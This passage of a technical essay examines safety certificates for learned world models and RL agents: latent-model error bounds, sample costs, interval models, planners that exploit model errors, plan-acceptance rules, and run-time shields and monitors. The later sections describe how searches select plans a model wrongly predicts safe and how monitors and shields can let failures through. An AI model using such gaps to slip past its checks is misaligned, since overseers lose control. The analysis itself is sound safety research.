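
1. Train a policy by any reinforcement learning method and record it acting in the environment.
2. Use the recordings to train an encoder, which turns each state s into a short binary code z, together with transition probabilities and rewards for the codes. With 9 bits there are 512 latent states.
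3. At the same time, train a distilled policy, which imitates the original one but sees only the code.
4. Run the distilled policy in the environment and measure how badly the latent model predicts each step.
5. Convert the average one-step mismatch into a bound on the error in V.
6. Compute V on the latent model by value iteration or with a standard model checker, and add the bound.

The guarantee covers only the distilled policy. The original network may act differently in two states that share a code, and the latent model can't represent the difference. An engineer who wants to use the certificate therefore has to deploy the distilled policy, which eventually earned about the same reward as the original in the paper's experiments.

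The encoder reserves some bits for labels such as "failed", so a failure state never shares a code with a safe one. The remaining bits are harder to train because the encoder tends to collapse, giving almost every state the same code. On one task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, it used only two codes until Delgrange and colleagues changed how they sampled the recordings.

### The bound

The mismatch has two parts, both averaged over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the environment:

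```
L_R = average of |R(s,a) − R̄(z,a)|
L_P = average of TV( P(next code | s,a), P̄(next code | z,a) )
```

A bar over a symbol means that it belongs to the latent model. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common.

For the failure value, the argument is short. Take a state s that isn't a failure state. The error in its value comes from errors in the values of its successors and from the mismatch in the step itself:

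```
|V(s) − V̄(z)|  ≤  γ × average of |V(s') − V̄(z')|  +  γ × mismatch at s
```

Now average both sides over the long-run distribution of states under the policy. One step later the distribution is still the same, so the average error D appears on both sides:

```
D  ≤  γ D + γ L_P,     so     D  ≤  γ L_P / (1 − γ)
```

For the total discounted reward, the bound is (L_R + γ K L_P)/(1 − γ), where K limits how much the latent model's values can vary. It has the same form as the bound d/(1 − r) for nonlinear plants, but relies on the discount factor γ instead of on errors shrinking in the plant.

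The proof relies on three assumptions. The first is discounting, without which the D on the right would not shrink and there would be no bound. The second is that the policy has a long-run distribution, so the process must keep returning to the same states. Training in episodes satisfies this because the simulator resets after each one. The third is that the data come from the distilled policy, since a different policy would visit different states and give the wrong average.

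### Estimating the mismatch from samples

P is unknown, so nobody can compute L_P directly. Delgrange and colleagues instead check how much probability the latent model gave to what happened next, and average the shortfall over T steps:

```
estimate = (1/T) × sum of [ 1 − P̄(observed next code | z, a) ]
```

With enough samples, the estimate settles at or above L_P, which keeps the bound valid. The number of steps comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. An accuracy of ε with probability at least 1 − δ requires ln(4/δ)/(2ε²) steps. The paper uses ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires about 33,000 steps. The standard inequality assumes independent samples, but consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so a single long run may need more.

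The estimate can be much too high in a random environment. If a state leads to one of two codes with probability 1/2 each and the model predicts these probabilities exactly, L_P is 0, but the estimate is 0.5. Delgrange and colleagues therefore expect the true mismatch to be lower than their figures. That reasoning doesn't apply in a deterministic environment, where the exact state determines the next code and the estimate converges to L_P itself.

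L_P can be large even for a sensible model. Suppose the air in a heated room warms by exactly 0.1 °C per step and the code records only the whole degree. The best latent model moves to the next degree with probability 0.1 at each step. The mismatch is 0.1 in the nine steps out of ten when the air stays in the same degree, and 0.9 in the tenth, when it moves to the next, so L_P is 0.18. This model matches the average rate of warming but can be far off on timing. Air that starts at 21 °C needs 50 steps to reach 26 °C, but the latent model gives a 4% chance of getting there within 20.

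### Results on five test environments

In the 2021 experiments, the estimate of L_P ended between 0.2 and 0.6 for most of the trained models. To bound the difference between the two values, this estimate must be multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 for γ = 0.99. Even an estimate of 0.2 gives a bound of about 20, although both values lie between 0 and 1 and so can't differ by more than 1.

The second version, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, trains on the mismatch itself, where the first had used a stand-in that didn't guarantee a small L_P. It also drops the assumption that the bits of the next code are independent. In one of their examples, a state leads to the goal with probability 1/2, but the best model with independent bits makes it 3/16 and puts 3/8 of the probability on codes that represent no state. The new version distilled policies up to ten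 times faster, and its models were generally better. These are the models that they went on to verify, with γ = 0.99 and the bound worked out from the published mismatch:

| Environment | State variables | Latent states | L_P (upper estimate) | Bound on error in V | V in the latent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 4 | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
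| Acrobot (two-link arm) | 6 | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.0022 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

All five bounds are vacuous. For the lunar lander, the bound falls below 1 only if γ is under 0.88, which corresponds to a horizon of about nine steps.

The models' errors are probably much smaller than the bounds. Delgrange and colleagues compared the total discounted reward in the latent model with the reward they observed, and the differences ranged from 0.04 to 4.3. The method scales rewards to between −1/2 and 1/2, so totals lie between −50 and 50. The largest difference is about 4% of that range. This comparison covers only rewards, though, and not the failure values in the table.

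Discounting also makes the failure values look better than they are. In the acrobot task, the policy fails if it doesn't reach the goal before time runs out. If the limit is the usual 500 steps, each failure counts as only 0.0066, so a value of 0.0022 could mean that the policy fails a third of the time.

### Later versions

The first bound is an average over all the states that the policy visits, whereas a user normally wants to know about runs from the start. Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, supply this:

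```
error in V at the start  ≤  L_P × (average episode length) / (1 − γ)
```

The episode length appears in the factor because the start is only one step of each episode, so a large error there hardly affects the average. For episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000.

Delgrange and colleagues used the method to plan routes through a grid of rooms patrolled by adversaries. One latent model describes each way of crossing a room, and a planner combines them. The estimates of L_P were between 0.48 and 0.78, so the bound again excludes nothing. Here V measures success instead of failure, so overestimating it is the dangerous error. For nine rooms and an agent with three lives, the latent model predicted 0.43 and the observed value was 0.01. The agent reached the target in 70% of the runs, so most of the discrepancy must come from how long it took. At that success rate, a value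 of 0.01 corresponds to arriving after about 420 steps. A value of 0.43 is possible only if the agent arrives within about 80 steps. They describe the observed values as close to the predicted ones, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The newest bound, from *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025), also covers policies other than the one that collected the data. It replaces 1 − γ in the denominator with 1/D − γ, where D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action. The bound exists only if D is below 1/γ. With γ = 0.99, the new policy can make an action at most about 1% more likely, and an increase of 0.5% doubles the bound. This is the first, very small step towards covering agents whose policies change with the model.

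In the 2026 position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange writes that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution.

### How errors add up over a horizon

Safety specifications usually have a time limit instead of a discount factor. Suppose the mismatch is at most e in every state that the policy can reach, not just on average. Run the environment and the latent model side by side from the same start. At each step, we can draw the two next codes jointly so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. The two runs then agree for all H steps with probability at least (1 − e)^H, and the model can be wrong about a failure only if they separate. The error in the probability of failure within H steps is therefore at most

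```
1 − (1 − e)^H  ≤  H e
```

For H = 1,000 this gives:

| Largest mismatch per step, e | H e | 1 − (1 − e)^H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

Even a per-step error of 0.001 makes the bound uninformative over 1,000 steps, because H e is then 1 and any two probabilities differ by at most 1. The sharper formula barely helps.

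Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the sharper form by tracking how much two distributions overlap. They also give an example where the error equals the bound, so no better formula exists without further assumptions. To see what this means for safety, suppose a model stays in a safe state forever, while the real environment moves from that state to failure with probability e at each step. With e = 0.001, the model predicts no failures, but the environment fails within 1,000 steps 63% of the time. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that progress has to come from training the model differently, because the analysis can't be tightened.

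Lobel and Parr's discounted bound is also too loose to support the earlier results. Even if the lunar lander's mismatch were 0.13 in every state, the failure value could be wrong by as much as 0.93.

Suppose the specification allows a failure probability of 0.001 over 1,000 steps. If the latent model predicts 0.0005, only 0.0005 is left for model error, so e can be at most 0.0000005. Certifying a failure probability near 0.001 therefore requires a per-step mismatch of around one in a million. Even the average mismatch of the best of the five test models is more than 100,000 times larger than that.

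### How many samples a certificate takes

Measuring a mismatch to within one in a million is itself hard because it takes so many samples. The 2024 paper uses a slightly smaller sample count, ln(1/δ)/(2ε²). For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and ε = 0.000001, this is 1.5 trillion steps. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would take 47 years, and a thousand simulators in parallel would take 17 days. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would take over 2,000 years.

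Certification needs less data if the latent model predicts every observed step with certainty. About three million steps without a wrong prediction are then enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the average mismatch is below one in a million. But this requires a model that is almost deterministic. In the room example, the estimate stays at 0.18 however long the recording is, and only a finer code can reduce it.

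Both counts are for the average mismatch, but H e needs a limit on the mismatch that holds in every state. Estimating one transition probability to within one in a million takes nearly two trillion trials, and the smallest of the five models has 1,024 state-action pairs.

A single fixed policy can also be tested directly. If it completes about 3,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps without a failure, its failure probability per run is below 0.001 with 95% confidence. This takes three million steps, as many as the latent model needs in the best case and 500,000 times fewer than it needs in the general case. Direct testing needs no encoder, discounting or distilled policy. It does require running a policy that might fail, but so does measuring L_P. If the only question is whether this policy meets this specification, direct testing seems clearly better. A latent model is more useful for learning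 how failures happen or predicting what a different policy would do.

### An average instead of a worst case

The latent model's bound is weaker than the balanced truncation theorem, which covers every input and needs no sampling. The latent model's bound can fail with probability δ, applies to one policy, and limits an average over the states that policy visits.

Because L_P is an average, a large error in a rarely visited state barely changes it. Suppose the policy enters a certain state once in 10,000 steps and always fails from there, but the latent model predicts that it continues safely. The mismatch in that state is 1, the largest possible, but it adds only 0.0001 to L_P. With γ = 0.99, the bound on the average error rises by less than 0.01. Over 1,000 steps, however, the policy has a nearly 10% chance of entering the state and failing.

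Dividing the average bound by a state's frequency also gives a bound for that state. This bound is large for rare states, and Delgrange and colleagues point out that in a continuous space the frequency of any single state is usually zero, which leaves the bound undefined.

One advantage of the latent model over linear reduction is that its mismatch includes modelling error if the recordings come from the real system. All the tests described here used simulators, so they do not account for the difference between the simulator and the real world.

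### Interval Markov decision processes

A worst-case guarantee is possible if the model is an interval Markov decision process, which keeps a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate. To find an upper limit on the failure probability, the checker uses the worst values within these ranges at every step. If a safe state leads to failure with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003 per step, the failure probability over 100 steps is between 0.095 and 0.26, and the checker reports 0.26. The result is sound as long as every range contains the true probability.

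The ranges can also include knowledge about which transitions are impossible, which can greatly tighten the bound. Suppose the system can fail only from a warning state, and the policy returns it from there to safety unless a second mishap occurs. Failure then takes two mishaps in a row. If each has a probability of at most 0.001, the probability of failure over 1,000 steps is at most about 0.001, while the general bound H e is 1. The improvement comes entirely from knowing that the system can't go from safe to failed in one step, which samples alone can't establish.

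In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) build such a model for policies that sample their actions from probabilities set by a neural network. They group nearby states into polyhedra. For each group, they use an optimisation program to compute the lowest and highest probability the network gives each action, and they use the equations of motion to find which states the action can lead to. If a range is too wide, they split the group. They prove that the failure probability computed this way is never lower than the true one.

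The method requires the equations of the environment, which they take to be deterministic, so that all the randomness comes from the policy. It also takes a lot of computation. These are their best bounds for each task:

| Task | Steps ahead | Upper bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small set of starts | 20 | 0 | 1 min |
| Bouncing ball, large set of starts | 20 | 0 | 33 min |
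| Adaptive cruise control | 7 | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | 0.057 | 69 min |

The number of steps is typically the most that the method could check within three hours. The bounds also depend heavily on how finely the method divides the states. With coarser groups, the bound for the same cruise control policy and the same cars was 0.62 instead of 0.031.

Without the equations, an engineer would have to estimate the ranges from data, which is harder than estimating averages. Recordings show how often a transition happens across the states of a group, but the range has to include the worst state in the group, which the recordings may have missed. In the room example, the air leaves its one-degree band with probability 0.1 on average, but the probability is 0 for most temperatures in the band and 1 for those just below its upper edge, so a sound range for the whole band runs from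 0 to 1. To get a narrower range from samples, the engineer would need a proven limit on how quickly the probabilities change across states, which has to come from knowledge of the system.

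## When the agent chooses its actions with the world model

Many agents simulate several plans in a world model and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The guarantees for a fixed policy don't cover such an agent, because its choice of actions depends on the model's errors.

### How a search exploits model errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's prediction of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 1. The plan with the best prediction will look, on average, about 3.2 better than it is. With a million plans, the figure is about 4.9. The overestimate grows even though the model is just as accurate, because the planner picks the plan that the model overestimates most, and the largest error tends to be larger when there are more plans.

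The search also leaves the region where the error was measured. A latent model's mismatch L_P is an average over the situations that one policy encounters, but a planner can choose actions that this policy never took. Even the Deep SPI bound allows only slight changes to the policy, and a planner exceeds that limit as soon as it replaces one action with another.

Control engineers such as Köhler and colleagues also plan with reduced models, but their error bound holds for every admissible input. It therefore holds for the input that the search finds, even if an optimiser chose it to make the error as large as possible.

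Learned models have no such protection. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested the cross-entropy method, a common planner, on a task called Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new ones near those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in the simulator after every round. The predicted cost kept falling, but the share of problems solved dropped from 56% after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

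They traced the failures on this task to mislabelled training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the recorded positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner then found oversized actions that the model, using the wrong rate, predicted would succeed. Retraining on corrected positions raised the success rate from 39% to 82%.

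Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved; in the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Earlier, in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found that planners that follow the model's gradient exploit its errors heavily, but that the cross-entropy method hardly does. They measured this on a maze task, PointMaze. Tian and colleagues also found no cases on that task where the final plan failed after an earlier one had succeeded, which helps to explain why the earlier paper's result was more reassuring.

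Tian and colleagues tried to detect bad plans using several scores computed from the model's predictions, including the predicted cost and the distance to the nearest training example. The best reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on a task with a robot arm, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such scores have little left to detect because the planner has already selected plans whose predictions look good. Limiting actions to the range seen in training helped on Wall but lowered success on two other tasks.

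The paper's own remedy, the round-trip check, uses a second small network to estimate the total action needed to get from one predicted state to the next. It then penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. The check raised success on Wall after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%. After 60 rounds, success with the check fell to 65%, perhaps because the longer search had begun to exploit the check as well. On one task where the planner already had few problems, the check lowered success from 67% to 52%.

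Agrawal and colleagues retrain the model instead. Gradient-based planning improved when they trained the model on small disturbances chosen to maximise its error, but not when they trained it on the true outcomes of the planner's own plans. After training on the disturbances, the gradient planner matched or beat the cross-entropy method in a tenth of the time. Neither remedy bounds the remaining error.

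### Bad planner or bad model?

When a plan fails, an engineer wants to know whether to fix the planner or the model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, split the loss into two parts by imagining the same planner with a perfect model:

```
planner's share = best possible result − result of the planner with a perfect model
model's share   = result of the planner with a perfect model − actual result
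```

They prove that recordings of the agent's behaviour can't separate the two, however long they are. Their proof uses a world with three possible first actions:

| First action | True chance of reward | Chance in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | p | 0 |
| a2 | 1 | 0 |

The planner compares only a0 and a1 and takes a0 if they look equal, so it always takes a0 and earns nothing. If p = 1, a perfect model would have led it to a1 and the full reward, so the whole loss is due to the model. If p = 0, a perfect model would have changed nothing, and the whole loss is due to the planner, which never considers a2. The recordings are identical in both cases because the agent never tries a1, so any estimate of the planner's share must be wrong by at least half the loss for at least one of these values of p.

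The learned model makes no errors on the action that the agent takes, so an engineer who estimated L_P from these recordings would get zero and might conclude that the model is excellent. Only trying a1 can show whether that is true. In 400 pairs of simulated worlds that differed in one untried action, trying that action raised the share of correct diagnoses from 50% to 100%. On a real machine, people may be unwilling to try it.

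### When a tiny error reverses a decision

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct choice either. Suppose action a0 succeeds with probability 0.5. Action a1 succeeds with probability 0.5 − ε/2, but the model predicts 0.5 + ε/2. The model's error is only ε, yet for any ε above zero it wrongly ranks a1 above a0.

Conversely, a model can get all its rankings right even if its mismatch is 1, the largest possible, because it is always wrong about something that doesn't affect the reward, such as the colour of a light. Zhu and colleagues conclude that someone judging a model has to compare its error with the advantage at stake in a particular decision.

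In the example, the wrong choice lowers the success probability by only ε/2, so a single reversal of this kind does little harm. Small errors become dangerous in long plans, where they add up, and in searches that select for them.

### Accepting one decision at a time

Zhu and colleagues propose a rule for accepting a plan that the model recommends. It compares the plan with a reference, such as what the agent would have done without the model, and computes

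```
T = S − B − ξ
```

S is the plan's predicted advantage over the reference, B is a bound on the error that the model can introduce into this comparison, and ξ allows for the limited number of simulated runs. The agent carries out the plan only if T = S − B − ξ is positive. If S = 0.30, B = 0.15 and ξ = 0.05, then T = 0.10 and the agent accepts the plan. If B were 0.28, T would be negative, and the agent would keep to the reference while someone collects more evidence about the model.

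Many agents plan again after every step, so the rule has to work repeatedly, and Zhu and colleagues prove that it does. The difference in expected reward between the new behaviour and the reference is a sum of the true advantages of the actions taken, averaged over the states that the new behaviour visits. The advantage is zero where the agent keeps to the reference and positive where it accepts the model's action, so the sum can't be negative, whichever states the agent visits. But the bounds must hold at every state that the agent could reach, which is a much stronger requirement than a small average error.

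The theorem shows that the agent's expected reward is at least as high as the reference's. An engineer can turn this into a safety guarantee by setting the reward to 1 for a run without a failure and 0 otherwise. The theorem then shows that the agent fails no more often than the reference, which helps only if the reference is safe enough.

The main difficulty is that B can be large. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the mismatch is at most e for every state and action. For a plan of H steps, B is H(H − 1)e. With 100 steps and e = 0.01, B is 99, and the total reward can't exceed 100. With the safety reward, B is 2(H − 1)e, about twice the bound for a fixed policy, because the rule compares two behaviours.

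For a small world, an engineer can establish e by sampling every combination of state and action many times. Like the control engineer's bound, the bound from this audit holds for any number of later plans, including those that a planner optimised against the model. But the audit takes a lot of data even for a toy problem. Suppose the problem has 16 states, four actions and eight steps, the confidence level is 95%, and the predicted advantage exceeds the bound on the model's true error by 1, out of a possible total of 8. By the paper's formula, guaranteeing acceptance then takes about 123,000 samples per combination, or 7.9 million in all. The audit also requires a world that doesn't change and that the engineer can put into any state, which usually means a simulator.

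No test can reliably settle a close decision with few samples. Zhu and colleagues prove that the number of samples must grow with the inverse square of the advantage. For example, telling a success rate of 50.1% from one of 49.9%, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes at least 166,000 trials.

In tests on worlds with 16 states, accepting every plan with a positive predicted advantage did harm in 5.1% of 11,520 decisions. The rule reduced this to 0.3%. Zhu and colleagues also report that the strict version may reject every plan when there is little data.

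### When B comes from calibration

Most real tasks have too many states for an audit, so B has to come from past cases. Conformal prediction sets this error limit by ranking earlier errors. For example, if the true advantage is known for 99 earlier decisions, the model's errors on them can be sorted from smallest to largest. If the next decision is of the same kind, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking that includes it. The probability that it exceeds the 95th of the earlier errors is therefore at most 5%. Zhu and colleagues refine this method with an uncertainty score for each decision.

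The condition "of the same kind" is crucial, and it can fail if users make different requests, someone retrains the model, or the planner searches for longer. For example, a limit calibrated on the Wall planner's plans after 11 rounds would be too low for its plans after 30.

The 5% also applies to all decisions and not just the accepted ones. If the agent accepts only one plan in ten, half of the accepted plans could be harmful without violating the guarantee. These are the main results and what each one rests on:

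| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Recordings can't separate planner errors from model errors | Proved |
| Accepted actions don't lower the expected reward | Proved, if B and ξ are valid at every reachable state |
| B from an audit | Proved at a chosen confidence, for a small, unchanging world that the engineer can sample freely |
| B from calibration | Holds only if later decisions resemble the calibration data |
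| Tool-use results | Measured, with B from calibration |

### The tool-use experiments

Zhu and colleagues tested the calibrated rule on language models that turn a user's request into calls to software functions. The agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, first wrote its own call. A second language model, Qwen-AgentWorld, served as the world model, proposed a revised call and predicted its consequences. The rule then chose between the two calls. A fifth of the requests served for calibration and the rest for testing. These are the success rates in percent on the three benchmarks:

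| | BFCL v4 | API-Bank | NexusRaven | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 69.1 | 65.0 | 56.3 | 63.5 |
| Always accept the revision | 22.5 | 66.7 | 63.2 | 50.8 |
| Accept if S is positive | 65.4 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 84.6 |
| Full rule | 78.1 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 91.6 |

The rule raised the average for another small agent, Qwen3-8B, from 74.0% for the agent alone to 92.0%. Always trusting the world model did more harm than good on average for both agents. For the Llama agent, the full rule scored 41 points higher than always trusting the world model. Requiring a positive predicted advantage added 34 of those points, and the two error terms added the other seven.

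However, the published figures contradict each other. On BFCL v4, the revised call was correct for 22.5% of the requests, and the full rule accepted the revision for 55.6%. Even if the rule accepted every correct revision and the agent's own call was right in all the remaining 44.4% of cases, success would be only 22.5 + 44.4 = 66.9%, but the paper reports 78.1%. The results for Qwen3-8B have the same problem.

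A competing rule, which accepts a revision when the world model is confident, shows a similar discrepancy. It accepted 99.6% of the revisions on API-Bank, so its success rate can differ by at most 0.4 points from that of always accepting. But the reported rates are 88.6% for this rule and 66.7% for always accepting. Either some of these numbers are wrong or the rules did not choose between the same pairs of calls, although the paper says they did. The average of 92% is therefore weak evidence until someone reproduces it, though the theorems don't depend on it.

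### Capable agents contain a world model

A verifier needs a world model and could get one from the agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned how its environment works, even if nobody built a world model into it. They also show how to extract this knowledge from the agent's choices.

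We can estimate the probability that action a in state s leads to state s' by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to try the action in s 100 times. The first goal is to end up in s' at most k times, and the second is to end up there more than k times. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice flips at around k = 30, the probability must be close to 0.3.

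The theorem assumes that the agent achieves every goal with up to n stages with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true transition probability, the error of the extracted estimate is then at most

```
√( 2 P (1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

The error shrinks as the agent handles longer tasks. But Richens and colleagues prove that we can't infer anything about the transition probabilities from the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate results. The original theorem covers agents that see the full state and don't act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, provided that δ is below one half.

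Richens and colleagues suggest using extracted models to check the safety of agents. This might help where humans have no good model of their own, but the extracted models could miss rare events. For a transition to failure with a probability of 0.001, the error bound is 0.0047 when n = 100 and δ = 0.1, so the agent may not have learned that the failure is possible. Reducing the bound to 0.0001 would require goals with over 200,000 stages. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from every state to every other, which rules out irreversible failures.

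An extracted model is also not an independent check, because it may contain the agent's own errors. If the agent has a false belief about some part of the world, its plan may pass the check because the model contains the same error. The theorem limits such errors only if the agent is as capable as the theorem assumes, which someone has to establish by testing the agent in the world.

### Certifying a world model in pieces

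No realistic agent is good at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses actions from its current state alone falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time.

Their test resembles the one above, but the two goals are to end up in s' exactly r times or exactly r + 1 times out of n. The second becomes more likely than the first when the transition probability exceeds (r + 1)/(n + 1). With n = 9 and a true probability of 0.73, an ideal agent chooses the second goal up to r = 6 and the first from r = 7. This places the probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and the estimate is the midpoint, 0.75. The error has one term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, instead of 1/√n, and another that is proportional to δ. In one experiment with n = 100, the guaranteed error bound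 was 0.67%, compared with 5.31% from the formula of Richens and colleagues.

The certification step needs the true transition probability, or a reliable estimate of it, from a simulator or other outside data. The certificate therefore shows that the agent knows something the engineer already knew. The certificate is useful for deciding which tasks to give the agent, but it can't replace a missing model of the world. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail the test. They also prove that where an agent performs badly, one can construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks good.

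In one experiment, a maze with 625 cells had a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This demonstration covers only two tasks, and the certificates don't stop a planner from using uncertified transitions. If an uncertified shortcut looks better in the agent's model, the search will take it unless something forbids it. Small errors also add up, so an error of 0.67% per step can change the probability of failure over 100 steps by up to about 49 percentage points.

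### Run-time checks and fallback actions

Another approach is to let the agent act but override it when its planned actions look unsafe. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a shield for a robot that must not spill a bottle. Before each short sequence of actions, the world model predicts the probability of a spill at every step. If the highest of these probabilities reaches a threshold, a fallback controller takes over. The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which requires calibration data similar to what the robot will encounter in use.

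The shield can only stop failures that the world model predicts. If the agent also plans with that model, the search favours plans that the model wrongly predicts to be safe, and the shield lets them through. A separate model is a better choice for the shield because it is less likely to have the same errors. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes one such system, Check-VLA, which checks a robot's committed actions against a separately trained world model with fixed parameters.

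Other monitors check for signs of failure during the run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and its choice of action is uncertain. Requiring both reduces false alarms, but the monitor raises no alarm if the robot confidently does the wrong thing in an unfamiliar scene.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates its monitor's alarm threshold on successful runs and guarantees that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will trigger a false alarm. It doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy the guarantee.

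*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibration also can't make up for what the model leaves out. If a robot's world model has no variable for a wet floor, it makes the same prediction for wet and dry floors, and no threshold can separate the two cases. The paper recommends that the world model supply information to a separate safety filter, which also checks whether the model applies and whether a backup action is still feasible.

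Feasibility matters because comparing predictions with observations reveals an error only after the robot has acted on the wrong prediction. By then, a car may be too close to an obstacle to stop. Asadi and Sharma's controller avoids this problem by accepting only plans that end where a known backup controller can keep the plant safe. It can check that a plan meets this condition because it has an exact full-order model, which an agent with only a learned world model lacks.

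## Whether such guarantees can be had for general AI agents

The guarantee for a linear plant depends on five conditions: engineers have a full-order model to compare with the reduced one, errors die out over time, the inputs stay within known limits, only a few outputs matter, and the safety limit is in the same units as the error. An AI agent that works among people and software may meet none of them.

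An agent that orders medicines for a hospital might read messages from doctors, run the purchasing software, bargain with suppliers and pay them. The hospital would want a proof that no essential medicine will run out and that the agent will do no other harm.

### A full model to compare with

Nobody has equations for a hospital and its suppliers, so there is no full-order model from which to compute a reduction error. The most ambitious substitute for such a model is physics itself. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are probably completely accurate in some domains, since effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to today's AI systems. If a world model were a proven abstraction of those theories, a guarantee about the model would also hold in the real world, as long as the specification kept the system within those domains. They expect this to require an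 immense amount of computation, and they note that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on the state of human cells, which someone would have to measure.

Critics consider these difficulties decisive. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply only to systems of symbols, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can collect the necessary starting data. He thinks that proving a DNA synthesiser can't produce a harmful virus, for example, would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

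Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be right every time. For the virus, Ammann would check each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no pairing could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check errs on the safe side, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

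This answers the demand for a whole-body simulation, but the check covers only infection, and a toxin can do harm without any virus. The check also needs a complete list of surface proteins and a rule that never misses a dangerous pairing. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown and that proving DNA safe is far beyond current science. A more modest proposal is a machine that makes only the sequences on an approved list. The proof then has to cover only the machine, but biologists have to vouch for the list.

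Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This seems weak to me. Such a system needs to be right about only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan and every response to it. The system's model may also consist of billions of weights that no human can audit. Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them more likely to hold.

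### Dynamics that forget errors

The error recursion gives no useful bound over long times when errors last or grow. In a heated room, a small error in the wall temperature hardly matters a week later. In the hospital, the agent can misread one message and cancel a contract, and the supplier may then sell its stock to someone else.

Dalrymple and colleagues rely on the bound already given for a fixed policy, (1 − e)^H, which holds even if errors don't die out. To guarantee 99% for an agent that takes 10,000 steps, the world model's probability of being wrong at each step must be at most about one in a million. Nobody has a way to show that a world model of a hospital is that accurate.

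Ammann proposes verifying only a short period of operation at a time. An advanced controller runs the system while a simple, trusted backup stands by. Before each step, a checker confirms that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Asadi and Sharma's controller relies on a backup in a similar way.

This could work well for the medicines. Suppose the hospital never uses more than 40 packs a day and an emergency order always arrives within 10 days. The backup is to place that order, which works if at least 400 packs are left. The checker therefore lets the agent carry on for another day only if the hospital has at least 440 packs now. If the agent can't give stock away or block the emergency order, the medicine will never run out, no matter how strangely the agent reasons or how many years it runs.

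But a backup helps only with harm that someone can still prevent after the agent's mistake. It can't recall patient records the agent has sent to the wrong address.

### A bounded set of inputs

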